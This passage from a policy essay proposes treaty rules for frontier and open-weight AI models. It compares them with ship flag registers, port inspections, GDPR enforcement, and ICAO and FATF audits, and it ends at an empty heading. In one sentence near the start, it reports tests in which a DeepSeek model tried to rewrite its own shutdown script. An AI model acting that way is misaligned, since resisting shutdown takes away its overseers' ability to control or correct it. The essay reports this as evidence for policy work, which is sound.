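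Newer evidence is more worrying, especially on hacking. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data because it planned to publish the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained on the full data and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The filtering lowered the score by about a tenth, after general progress had more than doubled it.

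Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those guardrails. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but that figure applies to the model before anyone retrains it. These tests measure what models can or will do, not how many attacks they have caused. Hacking skills also help defenders find and repair flaws.

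DeepSeek plans to compare each model with the strongest one that people can already download, as well as with leading closed models. The first comparison is fair to the developer, but it would make K3.1 Pro appear to add no risk, because Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test. If each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, the danger can rise steadily without any regulator refusing a model, so a law also needs a fixed limit.

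### Four possible treaty clauses

The releases of late 2026 came from three jurisdictions, so a treaty could easily lack one important producer. A state whose developers can train near-frontier models could stay out and let them publish the weights.

| Clause | What it requires within the treaty | If one producing state opts out |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | The same duties as for closed models | Little changes for users, but that state's models arrive without reports or risk assessments |
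| Testing before release | An independent test of the exact weights, without safeguards | Untested models spread, though parties can test them afterwards and warn the public |
| Licence above a capability level | Permission to publish models with listed dangerous abilities | A model that parties would refuse becomes available everywhere |
| Ban above a threshold | No publication of weights above a set amount of compute | The outsider becomes the only supplier of large open models |

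A clause requiring developers to test models before release would hold up best if a country that produces open-weight models stayed outside the treaty. Testing takes a developer a few weeks, which is hardly a reason for a country to leave the treaty, and the parties would still learn what their own companies' models can do. But a test alone does not stop a release, so a developer could publish a model after a bad result.

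A licence solves that problem but depends much more on which countries join the treaty. Once a developer outside the treaty publishes a model that can help make a biological weapon, refusing to license an equally capable model from a party's own developer protects almost nobody and gives the outside developer the market. The parties could still refuse to license even more dangerous models. A ban based on compute has the same weakness. It would also stop many harmless models and miss a small, efficient one that was good at hacking.

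Parties to the treaty could forbid websites to distribute a listed foreign model and cloud providers to run it, which would keep it out of most businesses. Criminals could still run it on eight chips of their own. The best starting point is probably to require testing and a separate approval for releasing weights, which regulators could refuse only if the model had an ability on a short list, such as helping with biological weapons. A broader licence or a ban would make sense only if the United States, China and the EU all joined, and even then the treaty would need a quick way to revise its limits when a developer outside it published a stronger model.

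## Ship registers, rented chips and the choice of the weakest law

If one country restricts how frontier models are trained or released, developers may be able to move the work to another. Shipowners have had a similar choice for about a century. A ship takes the nationality of the state that registers it, its flag state, and on the high seas it is normally subject only to that state's law. Many states run open registers, which accept ships whose owners are based elsewhere. Critics call these flags of convenience, because owners can use them to avoid taxes or stricter rules on safety and crews' working conditions.

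At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tonnes, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together, these ships made up about 45% of the world's capacity. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

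The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. Heidar (2026), president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, explains in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* how the tribunal has interpreted it. In a 1999 case, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the nationality of the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because the ship had no genuine link with that country. The tribunal held that the rule exists to make flag states control their ships properly, and that other states may not disregard a ship's flag because they think the link is missing. It took the same view in 2014 of the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian ship.

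Critics say these rulings support flags of convenience. Some also link them to the "shadow fleet" of ships that evade sanctions or safety rules and can register in states unable or unwilling to control them. Heidar replies that the tribunal decided only whether another state could disregard a flag, and has not ruled out other consequences for a flag state that fails in its duties.

An AI treaty could repeat the mistake if it required a developer to have a "genuine link" with its home state without defining the term. A company with little more than a postal address in a lenient state might then qualify. The treaty should name facts that an authority can check, such as where the company's managers and researchers work.

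### How port inspections changed the choice

Ships have to enter ports, where the local state can enforce the rules whatever flag a ship flies. Since 1982, European maritime authorities, later joined by Canada's, have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU).

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025) describes how Britain applies the system. Each ship has a risk profile based partly on its age, its operator's record and its flag. A high-risk ship is due for inspection every six months and a low-risk one every three years. If inspectors find a clear hazard, they detain the ship until the owner fixes the problem. A ship that is detained repeatedly is banned from ports throughout the region, for at least three months the first time and a year the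 second, and eventually for good. Changing its owner or flag does not end the ban.

Using a badly run register can therefore cost a shipowner more than it saves. The inspection and detention figures below come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and cover 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% |
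| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The three largest open registers are all on the group's White List of better-performing flags, though Panama is near the bottom. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so these rates don't describe each country's whole fleet. But the gap between Liberia and Cameroon is large enough to suggest that a register can be open to foreigners without being lax.

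DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* (2006) found that excluding low-standard ships put pressure on open registers to raise their standards. Meanwhile, traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registers with looser rules. She describes the result as competition for the middle ground rather than the bottom.

Port inspections have not fully solved the problem. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) records 688 detentions in 16,474 inspections in 2025, a rate of 4.18%, well above its level before the Covid-19 pandemic. In the Asia-Pacific region, the rate fell in 2025 while inspections reached a record 35,546, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Paris MoU also warns that some substandard ships pass along its members' coasts without entering a port, so inspectors never see them. Similarly, people can download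 an open-weight model from a foreign website without any authority having examined it.

### Ireland and the EU's privacy law

The EU's data protection regulation has the same text in every member state, but the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment usually leads cases against it. For Google, Meta and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million for unlawfully processing users' location data, after an investigation that began in 2020 (The Irish Times, *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches*, 2026). Rudl (*Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, 2026) calls Ireland a bottleneck and sees the delay as further evidence of its enforcement problem.

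Collecting the money takes even longer. The commission has imposed fines totalling about €4.5 billion, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies don't have to pay a fine until a court confirms it.

Other regulators have also found the Irish decisions too lenient. The Irish regulator's draft decision on Meta accepted that the company could rely on its contract with users as a legal basis for using their personal data (Echo Live's *Facebook parent company fined €390m by Data Protection Commissioner*). The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, rejected this. The Irish regulator then raised its fines to €390 million (Business Post's *Irish data watchdog increases fines on Meta to €390m*). When it challenged three of the board's decisions, an EU court confirmed that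 the board could give it binding instructions (The Brussels Times' *Personal data*).

The evidence that technology companies chose Ireland for weak privacy enforcement is mixed. Ireland imposed nearly €531 million of the €1.1 billion in data protection fines across Europe in 2025, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. Many American technology companies had also settled there before the GDPR applied, largely because of low taxes, so their presence does not prove they wanted a weak privacy regulator.

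An AI treaty that relied on each developer's home authority would have the same weakness. If that authority did not decide a case within a fixed period, perhaps six months, other parties should be able to take the case to the treaty body. The body's decisions would need to bind the home authority, as the European board's do. Companies would also need a right to challenge those decisions, but challenges can add years. The Law Society of Ireland's *WhatsApp can challenge EDPB decision* (2026) reports that the EU's highest court ruled in February that WhatsApp could contest the board decision that led to the company's €225 million fine.

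### What an AI company can move

A developer can escape a rule by moving only part of its operations. It can keep its researchers in one country, train the model in a second and release it from a third. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What moves | How quickly | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Weeks for a new subsidiary | Taxes, investors and export rules, if the whole company moves |
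| Chips the company owns | Months or years | Buildings, electricity and export licences |
| Training on rented chips | Days or weeks | Finding enough chips and transferring the data |
| Staff | Months | Visas, families and reluctance to move |
| Release | Minutes | Losing customers if a large market blocks the model |

Chinese companies provide the clearest evidence that training can move to another country. American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but they have generally not treated renting a chip in another country as an export. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore and later set up one in Malaysia. In November 2025, the Financial Times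 reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres in South-East Asia.

Governments have only partly addressed remote access. As Ansari recounts, a 2023 American executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, and for reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, so most sites would have been exempt. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they might need a licence to train models for Chinese customers if they knew the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clearer powers over rented chips. Malaysia has required permits to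 export or tranship advanced American AI chips since July 2025, but the rule doesn't cover using them from abroad.

A company can also move its headquarters, although its original country may still claim authority over it. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal under Chinese export rules.

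### Is there a race to the bottom?

These companies moved their training to obtain chips, not to avoid safety tests. Their moves prove that offshore training is practical, but not that developers choose countries for weak AI safety laws or that governments weaken their laws to attract developers.

Some other evidence supports this. Meta withheld multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation there, though its complaint was largely about privacy law. The same year, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and the governor vetoed the bill. But companies have an interest in making such threats, and the governor gave several reasons for the veto. Illinois, by contrast, later added mandatory audits to the text it copied from California.

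Trager and colleagues predict that competition among states "could lead to a 'race to the bottom'" on regulation, but no one has yet shown this for frontier AI safety laws. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because developers have had few strict rules to escape. A company is unlikely to move abroad to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might move to avoid a ban on its next model.

### A training run in three countries

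Suppose a developer incorporated in state A rents a site with 900 H100 chips in state B, and sells the finished model to a customer in state C. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s) in a number format commonly used for training. In practice a training run might use 40% of that. The site's useful speed is then:

900 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.56 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

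At that speed, 900 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 32 days. The earlier estimate of 13 days was based on each chip performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The run takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Under the thresholds Trager and colleagues suggest, the developer needs a licence but the operator does not, because it has fewer than 1,000 chips. As a result, nobody in B has to report the run.

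| State | What it can learn | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer's home | The plan, before training starts, if the developer reports it | Refuse a licence, order the developer to stop, or fine it |
| B, where the chips are | The customer's identity and use of chips, if the operator must report them | Inspect the site and stop the run |
| C, the customer's home | Details of the finished model, when the developer offers it for sale | Keep the model off its market |

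State A, where the developer is based, should act first, because it can require a report before training begins. Its law must cover the developer's work abroad, or the developer could avoid the licence by renting chips across the border. State B, where the chips are, has to act if the developer doesn't report or A is not a party to the treaty. B's law should therefore base the reporting requirement on how much compute a customer uses, as well as how many chips the operator has. If A and B both stay outside the treaty, State C, where the model is offered, can refuse it but can't stop anyone from training it.

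### Citizens and companies abroad

A's control over training in B depends on nationality jurisdiction. Older treaties require states to use this power, but only within limits.

Article VII(1)(c) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to banned activities by its nationals anywhere in the world. The clause covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. The same clause in an AI treaty would require a country to prosecute a citizen who carried out a banned training run abroad, but not the company that employed her. An AI clause should cover both, since the company usually pays for the chips and keeps the model.

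Article 4 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires each party to establish jurisdiction over bribery that takes place even partly on its territory. If a manager in A approved a secret run in B, a similar rule would let A prosecute regardless of the manager's nationality. But the article requires a party to cover its nationals' bribery abroad only if its legal system already lets it prosecute nationals for crimes abroad. An AI treaty should drop that condition, because otherwise a state could cite its own legal tradition as a reason not to cover what its nationals do abroad.

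Britain went further than the bribery convention required. Its offence of failing to prevent bribery also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain. An equivalent AI law could cover a foreign developer with a sales office in London. But a state can't send its inspectors or police into another country without permission. A could fine its developer for a run in B, but it would need B's help to get the operator's records.

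A company's nationality can also be hard to determine. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company that supplied electricity in Spain as Canadian, because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada. Belgium said its citizens owned most of the shares, but the court did not let it bring a claim on their behalf. By that test, a developer's subsidiary in country B has B's nationality, even if its parent in country A makes every decision.

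Shipping companies have used this separation extensively. The economist Vuillemey describes how they put individual ships into separate subsidiaries and used "last-voyage flags" to avoid responsibility for disposing of old ships. He finds that evading responsibility was a dominant motive. A developer could similarly create a subsidiary for one risky training run, transfer the weights to another company and close the subsidiary before anyone sued it.

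The simplest answer is to put the duty on the parent company. State A's law could require a developer to ensure that no company it controls carries out an unreported training run in any country. Control should mean either owning more than half the shares or having the power to direct training. Otherwise, a parent could avoid the rule by holding 49%. The parent should remain liable after the subsidiary closes.

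### When two countries give opposite orders

Such rules can leave a company unable to obey one government without disobeying another. In 1982 the United States ordered foreign subsidiaries of American companies to stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors anyway. The company obeyed France, and the United States barred it from receiving American exports. President Reagan lifted the measures that November after several allies protested.

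An AI developer could face the same problem over records. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If a foreign developer trained a model in Shanghai, its home authority might demand the training logs while China forbade the developer to send them.

The bribery convention requires parties that could prosecute the same case to consult if one of them asks. Consultation helps decide where to hold a trial, but it could take longer than a 32-day training run. An AI treaty needs an order of priority. The developer's home state should decide on its licence, and the state with the chips should carry out inspections. If either orders a halt, the run should stop until the treaty body has done a quick review. No party should punish a company for obeying another party's lawful order under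 the treaty.

Countries without developers or chips also want some power over dangerous foreign models. Caputo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a British law on frontier AI should cover any company whose systems might foreseeably do serious harm in Britain. This would let Britain act in an emergency even if the developer had no British office. But a frontier model could foreseeably harm almost every country, so dozens of governments could claim authority over it. Under a treaty, the clause is better as a last resort, used only when neither the developer's home state nor the state with the chips acts.

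### What operators could report

Duties on compute operators apply wherever the developer is incorporated. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim for operators to count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold. Operators could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. Identity checks would cover the customer's ultimate owners and stated purpose.

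In the example, an operator required to report at a quarter of the threshold would report on the ninth day, after about 175,000 chip-hours. State B could then ask State A whether the developer had a licence while more than three weeks of training remained.

A customer could try to avoid this by dividing the work among several operators. If it used five equally, each would provide only 140,000 chip-hours and none would have to report. The operators might also be in different countries, although splitting one run between distant sites is technically harder. National authorities would therefore need lower reporting thresholds and a shared record of customers and their parent companies, so that the treaty body could add up each customer's chip-hours. A developer that used a false name or a front company could still escape detection for a while.

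State A may also have authority over the operator. American cloud companies run data centres in many countries, and American law could require them to report large customers at all of them. This would help where the host country was outside the treaty, but a local operator could rent out the same chips without reporting its customers. Parties to the treaty could refuse to sell new chips to operators that don't report.

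Trager and colleagues point to a useful rule in existing export-control groups, whose members agree not to undercut one another by selling what another member has refused to sell. Under an AI version, a party that received a developer's application would check whether another party had already refused the developer a licence. If so, it could approve the run only after hearing the reasons for the refusal. Developers would then find it much harder to ask one government after another until one agreed.

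### Somebody to answer the letter

A foreign developer may have no office or property in a country where it sells a model, which leaves the authority there with nobody to question. The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring the developer to appoint a local representative. The representative must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations, and must tell the AI Office why.

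South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users. A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic agent if it meets any of several size thresholds, such as an average of one million daily users in Korea. The law treats the agent's breaches as the company's own. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

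A local representative, such as a law firm in Seoul, makes it easier to deliver an order but can't switch off chips in another country. The treaty should require each representative to hold the developer's main safety documents and have authority to accept legal orders. It could also require a developer with no local assets to deposit money or buy insurance, so that a fine could be collected. These requirements would not affect a company that trained a model in secret and never offered it abroad.

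### Closing the market

Limiting market access to certified states is the closest equivalent to banning a ship from port. The proposal by Trager and colleagues would also let certified states deny chips and other inputs to uncertified ones. They suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Governments would normally rather let others give up trade to punish an offender, but under this rule a government that failed to punish one would lose its own access to certified markets.

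The threat of trade restrictions could be powerful. A study cited by Trager and colleagues found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. But they acknowledge that if a major market left, other countries might follow and the system could unravel. Software is also harder to stop at a border than goods. The import rule they propose would cover products with uncertified AI anywhere in the supply chain, which seems unworkable for, say, a car whose designers used a foreign chatbot. Starting with frontier models and the cloud services that offer them would be more practical.

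The main legal objection is that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict discrimination between members' goods and services. Trager and colleagues reply that the rules allow measures necessary to protect life or health, if governments do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. Judges would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, and would ask whether a less restrictive alternative was available.

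A dispute about shrimp suggests how this might work. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban but ruled against the way it was applied, because the United States had insisted on essentially the same rules as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system.

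An AI certification scheme would be more likely to survive a challenge if it followed the same approach. It should be open to every country, judge results instead of demanding identical laws, and give any state that fails reasons and a right of review. The WTO agreements also contain security exceptions, but a panel ruled in 2019 that a government's use of them is subject to some outside review. A case might never reach a final ruling, because since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals.

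Closing markets would work best against a small state that had set itself up as a haven, because its developers would depend on customers abroad. An American or Chinese developer could earn a great deal at home even if every other market refused its models. If the United States or China stayed outside the treaty, the parties' main leverage over it would be the chips and chipmaking equipment it still had to buy from them.

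## How aviation and money-laundering reviews check national laws

Closing markets to states with inadequate AI laws would require someone to judge those laws. International bodies already judge national laws in aviation and finance, each applying the same method to every country it reviews. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, audits how governments oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews national measures against money laundering and terrorist financing. Both have found that states are better at passing laws than at enforcing them.

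### The aviation audit

By January 2025, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 member states. The auditors examine the government's aviation authority, not the airlines. They look for eight "critical elements". The first five cover what a state has set up, and the last three cover what it does in practice. The average scores below come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* and cover 159 states.

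| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. An authority with staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

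In 2024, states scored 21 points higher for their aviation laws than for resolving the problems they found. The gap was much wider in some regions, such as West and Central Africa, where states averaged 82.6% for legislation and 35.7% for resolving problems. Over the decade, the worldwide average rose by 9.6 points for the first five elements but by only 3.7 for the last three.

Staffing explains part of this. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified people. About 40% have no working procedure for escalating penalties, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline fails to correct a fault.

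The scores come from a standard list of protocol questions, 790 of them in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Auditors mark each one satisfactory or not satisfactory, and leave out those that do not apply, such as questions on aircraft design in a country that designs none. The result is the state's effective implementation score:

Score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

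A state with 700 applicable questions and 483 satisfactory answers would score 69%, which was the world average in 2025 according to ICAO. The United Arab Emirates is near the top with 98.86%, according to the state news agency WAM. A determined government can rise quickly in the ranking. Oman's Civil Aviation Authority says the country climbed from 133rd place in 2020 to fifth in 2025. But among states that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, 50 results improved, by 21 points on average, and 39 got worse, by 15 points on average.

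The formula gives every question the same weight, so a state can make up for having too few inspectors by writing good manuals. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating a separate score for questions that strongly affect operational safety.

ICAO also has a stronger warning, the "significant safety concern". It issues one when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by, for example, letting an airline keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements. All member states receive the technical details and can decide how to respond. Zimbabwe resolved a concern about its air navigation services in 2026, according to ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026). ICAO can also record a finding when a state does not properly answer a mandatory request for information.

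### From a poor rating to lost routes

ICAO's member states can ban an airline, although ICAO itself cannot. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation authorities against ICAO standards since the early 1990s. Two-thirds of the authorities assessed in the first round were deficient, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). The FAA does its own assessment, so a low ICAO score does not automatically lead to US restrictions.

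The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and all others it assesses in Category 2. Its *IASA Results Definitions* lists missing laws, too few trained staff and weak surveillance among the possible grounds for a Category 2 rating. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer scrutiny, but cannot add new ones with their own aircraft and crews. Airlines that had no flights there at the time of the assessment cannot start any.

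Mexico spent 28 months in Category 2, during which American airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own codes on Mexican-operated flights (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*). Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% to about 27% (Argus, *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating*, 2023). Because faults in their regulator had caused this loss, the airlines had a strong reason to press the government to fix the regulator.

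Thailand's case shows a weakness of having two bodies assess safety separately. ICAO raised a significant safety concern in 2015, and Thailand resolved it in 2017. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the FAA restored the country's top rating only in April 2025. The delay may have done little harm, since Thai Airways had ended its loss-making American flights shortly before the downgrade, according to ch-aviation. An eight-year delay would do severe damage to a country with a large AI industry. An AI treaty should therefore tie trade restrictions to one common finding and require a new review within, say, 90 days of the state reporting that it has fixed the problem.

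The American method of freezing growth is worth copying. Parties could stop approving new chip exports to a state that failed its review but let its existing data centres and AI services keep running. Governments would probably find this easier to impose than a complete ban.

### How the FATF grades countries

The FATF gives each country two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, reviewers compare the country's laws and institutions with 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers, and rate it from compliant to non-compliant on each. For effectiveness, they rate the country from high to low on 11 outcomes, including whether the authorities convict money launderers and confiscate their profits. The FATF introduced the effectiveness ratings in 2013 because a country could copy the recommendations into its laws without bringing a case.

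The reviewers are mostly officials from other countries, such as lawyers, financial supervisors and police, with support from the FATF's staff or one of its regional partner bodies. They read the laws, visit the country for about two weeks, interview officials and bank staff, and examine statistics and cases. Member governments debate the report before the FATF publishes it.

Poor marks of either kind can lead the FATF to put a country on its grey list, a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. In the round of reviews that began after 2013, a country became a candidate for listing if it fell clearly short on 20 or more recommendations, or if it received the lowest mark for six or more outcomes. It then normally had a year to improve. If it did not make enough progress, the FATF could agree an action plan with its government and list it. The FATF puts the most serious cases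 on a separate black list, which has long included Iran and North Korea, and asks its members to take stronger measures against them.

The gap between law and practice is even clearer in money-laundering reviews than in aviation reviews. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But while about half of the countries had the rules needed to identify the real owners of companies, only about one in ten were getting effective results from them.

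Trager and colleagues expect their proposed certification body to assess outcomes too, as the FATF does.

### What grey-listing does

Estimates of the economic cost of gray-listing vary. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer international bank payments, while the number they sent did not change. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no significant average effect on international capital flows.

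These studies measure different things over different periods. Countries on the list also tend to have other problems that deter investors, and statistical methods can only partly separate the effects of those problems from the effect of being listed. The IMF paper's figure therefore suggests that listing can be expensive, but it is less useful as a forecast for any one country.

The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Julia Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF required. Pakistan, which the FATF listed in 2018, passed more than a dozen related laws in 2020 and came off the list in 2022. However, the FATF's own effectiveness marks suggest that such laws often do not lead to more convictions.

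### Objections to grading countries

Critics of both systems suspect political bias. One told Courthouse News that the technical reasons for Mexico's downgrade masked economic motives, since the downgrade blocked new routes just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. But it also restricted American airlines' ticket sales, and the FAA sent experts to help Mexico recover its rating, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. The FATF's defenders can answer that Pakistan had a published action plan and left the list after completing it.

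Bias is easier to see in the treatment of powerful countries. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest marks for identifying the owners of companies, but the country's other marks kept it off the grey list. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting under it. Smaller financial centres can reasonably complain that nobody penalised the United States for this.

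Critics also complain that reviews reward paperwork. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) describes training for more than 110 auditors on how to tell whether people use a process or it exists only formally. Even good auditors can miss a failure in a generally strong system. The United States has long scored well above the world average, yet the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes of that plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Likewise, a high score for an AI regulator would not prove that it had judged a particular model correctly.

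Reviews also take officials away from other work, which is hardest on poor states. ICAO lets countries delegate tasks to a shared regional body, although each country remains responsible for the result. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria so that the least developed countries would normally face the listing process only if they posed a significant risk. An AI treaty could give states with no frontier developers or large data centres a much shorter review.

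Over-compliance by banks is harder to prevent. A bank may earn only a few hundred dollars from a risky customer and face a fine of millions, so it often closes the account. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of companies that sent migrants' money to their families in Somalia. The FATF says banks should judge customers individually, and in 2025 it revised its standards to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, but it cannot force a bank to keep a customer. Compute operators could react similarly by refusing every university in a listed country. The treaty should state which customers a listing does not affect, such as those using too little compute to train a large model.

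### A draft review for AI laws

A review of AI implementing laws should combine ICAO's standard questions with the FATF's separate marks for results. It could have four parts.

| Part | What reviewers would do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Compare the statute with each treaty duty and apply it to standard test cases | The law counts each training run separately, although the treaty counts them together |
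| The regulator | Check its budget, vacancies, computing power and legal powers, and interview staff without managers present | It may enter a data centre but has no engineer who can read the logs |
| Real cases | Choose files at random and follow each one from the first report to the outcome | Officials found a breach and took no action for eight months |
| A test notification | Send an unannounced mock incident and time the response | Nobody can legally pass the report to another country |

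The test cases would reveal differences that reviewers might miss if they only read the statutes. Every authority could receive the earlier example of a developer whose training passes the threshold only if all its runs are added together. If one authority said the developer must report and another said it need not, the parties would know that their authorities were applying the threshold differently.

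Reviewers should choose the case files themselves, because a regulator would offer its best work. If the regulator mishandles one case in five, a random sample of ten has about an 89% chance of including at least one mishandled case. In a country with only a few developers, reviewers could read every file.

For the test notification, the treaty organisation might report on a Saturday night that an AI agent had broken into companies in two other countries. The authority would have to find the right official, contact the developer and show that it could alert both governments within 24 hours. The IAEA already runs exercises to check whether countries' contact points would respond to a nuclear accident. An AI exercise should use invented companies and be clearly labelled, so that nobody mistakes it for a real attack.

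Reviews should score law and practice separately. If a review combined 60 questions on the text of the law with 40 on practice, a state with a perfect statute could pass only ten of the practical questions and still score 70%, slightly above the present world average in aviation. A few requirements, such as the power to stop a training run, should also be mandatory for passing, whatever the state's other scores.

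Before publishing a failing mark, the reviewers should give the government their written findings and time to reply. The FAA's 2024 notice describes a similar step, with at least 15 days between the written findings and a final discussion.

### Reviewing the United States and China

Neither country would trust a team led by the other, and each would doubt a team that excluded its own experts. A team of six might have a leader from the treaty organisation, four members from other countries and one from the rival. The reviewed country could object to a particular person but not to the whole team. It should have no veto over the report, just as reviewed countries have none in the OECD's reviews of anti-bribery laws.

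Such a review would reveal far less than an inspection of a training run. The team would need statutes, budgets, staff records and case files, but no model weights or training code. Case files might still contain useful technical details, so the rival's reviewer could help draw the random sample and attend the interviews while the other members read the sensitive files. In China, the team would also need to ask about instructions from Communist Party bodies, because the regulator's formal powers might not show who made a decision.

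The FATF has published critical reviews of both the United States and China, so reviewing them is feasible, but punishing them would be much harder. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) rated China Category 1 and Bangladesh Category 2. Those ratings may well be fair, but they offer little evidence of how a great power would respond to a downgrade. If the United States or China failed an AI review, the main consequence would probably be that the other stopped carrying out some of its own duties. The treaty should let the other country suspend only specified duties, and only until a new review, so that one bad result does not end the agreement.

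Secret programmes would remain largely out of reviewers' reach. The convention that created ICAO does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, and the scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues has a similar exemption. Reviewers could still examine who may exempt a project as secret, whether that person must give reasons, and whether a domestic inspector with security clearance checks the decision. They could also ask the state how much computing capacity it has exempted in total. These checks would not reveal an undeclared laboratory; finding one would take intelligence, inspections or a whistleblower.

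### How often to review

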